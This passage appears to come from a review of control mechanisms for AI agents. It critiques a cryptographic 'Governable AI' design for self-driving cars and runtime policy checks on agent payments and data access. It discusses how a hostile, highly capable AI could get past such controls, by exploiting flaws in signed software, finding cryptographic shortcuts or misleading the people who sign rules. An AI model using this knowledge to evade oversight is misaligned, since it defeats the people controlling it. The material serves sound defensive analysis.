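*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) makes a much bolder claim for cryptography, arguing that even an AI with "infinite intelligence" and the worst possible intentions could not break its mechanism. Its main example is a self-driving car. The AI runs on one computer and sends commands to a separate controller, where a rule checker either passes each command to the steering and brakes or replaces it with a safe one. For instance, if the AI requests too sharp a turn, the checker reduces the angle to the maximum allowed at that speed.

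Their formal proof has four main steps:

1. The controller starts only software with a valid signature, so the checker is the one its developers signed.
2. The checker loads only rules with a valid signature, so the rules are the ones the responsible authority signed.
3. The checker applies those rules exactly as written.
4. Some set of rules turns every possible command into an acceptable one, whatever state the car is in.

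It follows that the car receives only acceptable commands. But steps 3 and 4 are assumptions, and together they already imply that a correct checker with correct rules gives acceptable commands. Cryptography contributes the first two steps, which prevent anyone from replacing the checker or the rules. This protection is useful but much narrower than the paper's claim. How far the proof applies to a real car depends on six premises.

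Car makers can easily run the AI and the controller on separate computers. The AI still has to send commands to the controller, so one connection remains, and the software that reads those commands becomes the obvious target.

Assuming no hardware attacks is reasonable for an AI that controls only software. The assumption excludes a human accomplice who tampers with the hardware, and Wang and colleagues also exclude a robot that solders a new wire to the controls.

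The most serious gap in the technical argument is that the controller's software may have exploitable flaws. The checker is small and has no memory of its own, so engineers could plausibly test it exhaustively or prove it correct. But the controller also runs Linux, which is far larger. Checking signatures at start-up detects altered code, but not mistakes in the original code. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows every vulnerability in the system, and such an attacker could exploit a flaw in correctly signed software after it starts.

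A large quantum computer could recover the private keys of the signature methods that Wang and colleagues suggest, such as RSA-3072 and Ed25519, without trying every key. Nobody has proved that an ordinary computer would have to try them all either. Wang and colleagues write that an infinitely intelligent AI could only try every key, which would take far longer than the Earth will last, but such an AI is the attacker most likely to find a shortcut that human mathematicians have missed.

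The signing keys stay inside chips, and people use them only on offline machines, which protects them strongly against theft. But the people who sign new rules could still be misled into approving a bad one. Wang and colleagues allow for a rule that several people must sign, which helps if those people examine it independently.

The argument depends most on the premise that the rules are adequate, which Wang and colleagues treat as outside their subject. A limit on steering angle is easy to write, but a rule that separates an honest invoice from a forged one is much harder, because the difference may not appear in the payment record. Even a good rule needs accurate information. If the car's camera misses a pedestrian, the checker can correctly apply "brake for obstacles" and the car still will not brake.

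The experiments don't test the difficult premises. GPT-4o-mini planned routes on small grid maps and succeeded in 90%, 70% and 10% of trials as the maps grew from 3×3 to 7×7. When the checker rejected illegal moves and let the model try again, the model succeeded every time. On a grid, one short rule ("stay on the road") covers everything that can go wrong, so there was never any doubt that the rules were adequate.

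The mechanism also doesn't withhold a completion secret. The steering motor acts on any command that reaches it, so an intruder who takes over the controller can turn the wheels without a key. The mechanism is best understood as a software check whose program and rules are signed.

### Permitted actions that combine into harm

An agent with permission to read confidential files and to email people outside the company can leak the files without exceeding either permission. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that existing policy engines miss this because they judge each request separately. Tallam's design keeps a record of the agent's session and can forbid outside email once the agent has read something confidential.

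This remedy is sensible, but a simple version will block legitimate work. For example, an agent that reads a confidential contract in the morning might be unable to email a different supplier in the afternoon. Tallam has built the core of the policy engine but has not yet tested the full system with live agents.

Payments raise the same problem when nobody keeps a running total. Uchibeke's sample passport lists a daily cap of $25,000, but version 1.0 evaluates each call separately. A draft of the next version adds a running total.

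Ciliberto and colleagues handle this well. Their ledger records the maximum cost of each payment before the Airlock asks the provider to make it. If the ledger already holds *b* in commitments and the budget is *B*, a new payment of up to *q* needs a proof that

*b* + *q* ≤ *B*

The Airlock runs one call at a time, so two payments can't both use the same remaining money. A total limit is also less restrictive than a limit on each payment. With a total limit of €2,000, the agent can book one hotel night at €900 and two at €500, which cost €1,900 together. A cap of €600 per night would also keep three nights within €2,000, but it would forbid the €900 night.

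Signatures don't solve this problem by themselves, because each one covers a single payment. Giving the agent a separate account that holds only $10,000 and can't be overdrawn is simpler than using a ledger with proofs. The account balance then limits the total, however the agent splits the payments.

Checks can also interfere with one another. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) studies systems in which one check corrects an action after another has approved it. Suppose an agent orders 10,000 parts at a recorded price of $2 each. The authority check approves the $20,000 order because the limit is $50,000. A data check then corrects the recorded price to the true price of $8. The company is now about to place an $80,000 order that no one with enough authority has approved.

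Besanson's remedy is to make the corrections first and then run every check again on the final version. The order of corrections matters too. Suppose another check reduces any order that exceeds a $40,000 budget:

- If it runs before the price correction, it sees a $20,000 order and changes nothing. The correction then raises the cost to $80,000, and the final round of checks refuses the order.
- If it runs after the price correction, it reduces the order to 5,000 parts at a cost of $40,000, which can go ahead.

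In Besanson's model, the order of two such corrections changed the result in 86 of 243 cases. The proof that rechecking works covers one action at a time and assumes that nothing relevant changes between the last check and the action. Adding checks also doesn't catch an error that none of them tests for.

A signature on the exact order gives some protection here. If a program corrects the price after the officer has signed, her signature no longer matches, and the supplier's system can refuse the order until she signs again. The company can't accidentally skip this recheck, but it has to wait for her.

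### Delay, waiting, keys and outages

Automatic checks take very little time. Tallam reports decisions in a few microseconds and Kodathala in at most 0.03 milliseconds, though a check on a separate server also needs a network trip. Even at Uchibeke's 53 milliseconds, an agent that makes 10,000 tool calls a day would wait only about nine minutes for decisions. Human review of the same calls, at two minutes each, would take 333 hours, or a full day's work for about 42 people.

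Waiting for a person often takes much longer than the review itself. If the officer looks at requests at 10 am and 4 pm, one that arrives at 4:05 pm waits almost 18 hours for a two-minute review. During that time, a price may change or the approval may expire. A software check that requires her approval has the same delay, because the cryptography doesn't cause it.

All three arrangements need some key management. Kodathala's gateway needs a key for every user, and Uchibeke's service needs a signing key for its passports and records. An administrator can usually replace these keys quickly, but replacing the officer's signing key takes longer, and a lost decryption key may be irreplaceable.

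A check that fails closed also blocks legitimate actions while it is down. A policy server that runs 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. If each action also needs a separate, equally reliable key service that fails at different times, the total rises to about 17.5 hours. Operators of the Open Agent Passport can choose to let requests through during an outage, although Uchibeke intends this for development and for migrating old systems. Operators of a missing-secret gate don't have that option, so even an urgent payment has to wait until the service recovers.

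Some actions are too frequent or varied for a person to approve. A programming agent may run hundreds of different commands in an hour, and no one can write a precise rule for each or judge them all sensibly. A sandbox works better for these actions because it limits which files and networks the agent can reach, whatever commands it runs. But it can't replace rules about spending. Uchibeke gives the example of an agent that is allowed to charge up to $100 per transaction and tries to charge $500. A sandbox that lets the agent contact the payment service will let the charge through, but a policy check will stop it.

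### Where software is enough

A software check on a separate server is enough when the company mainly worries about its own agent, trusts the people who run the server, and can tolerate the worst action the check would allow. Payments of $40 to registered suppliers fit this description if there is also a daily limit. Software is also the better choice for drafting documents or changing a test system, where mistakes are easy to undo.

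A verification gate is worth adding when the company's own servers could be compromised. The $250,000 payment is a good case because, without the gate, an intruder who takes over the policy server could send it without the officer's approval. She approves few payments of that size, the bank can check her signature, and a delay of several hours does little harm. The company should still run the software check first, since it can reject requests to pay unknown accounts before they take up her time.

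Withholding a secret adds protection when the company can't rely on the receiving system. A vendor that delivers an encrypted software release to hundreds of customers' servers can't guard them all, but it can withhold the key until the release manager approves it. For the supplier's payment, the company may reasonably decide to trust the bank instead.

Before paying for any of these, a company should list every credential the agent and its tools can reach and remove the ones they don't need.
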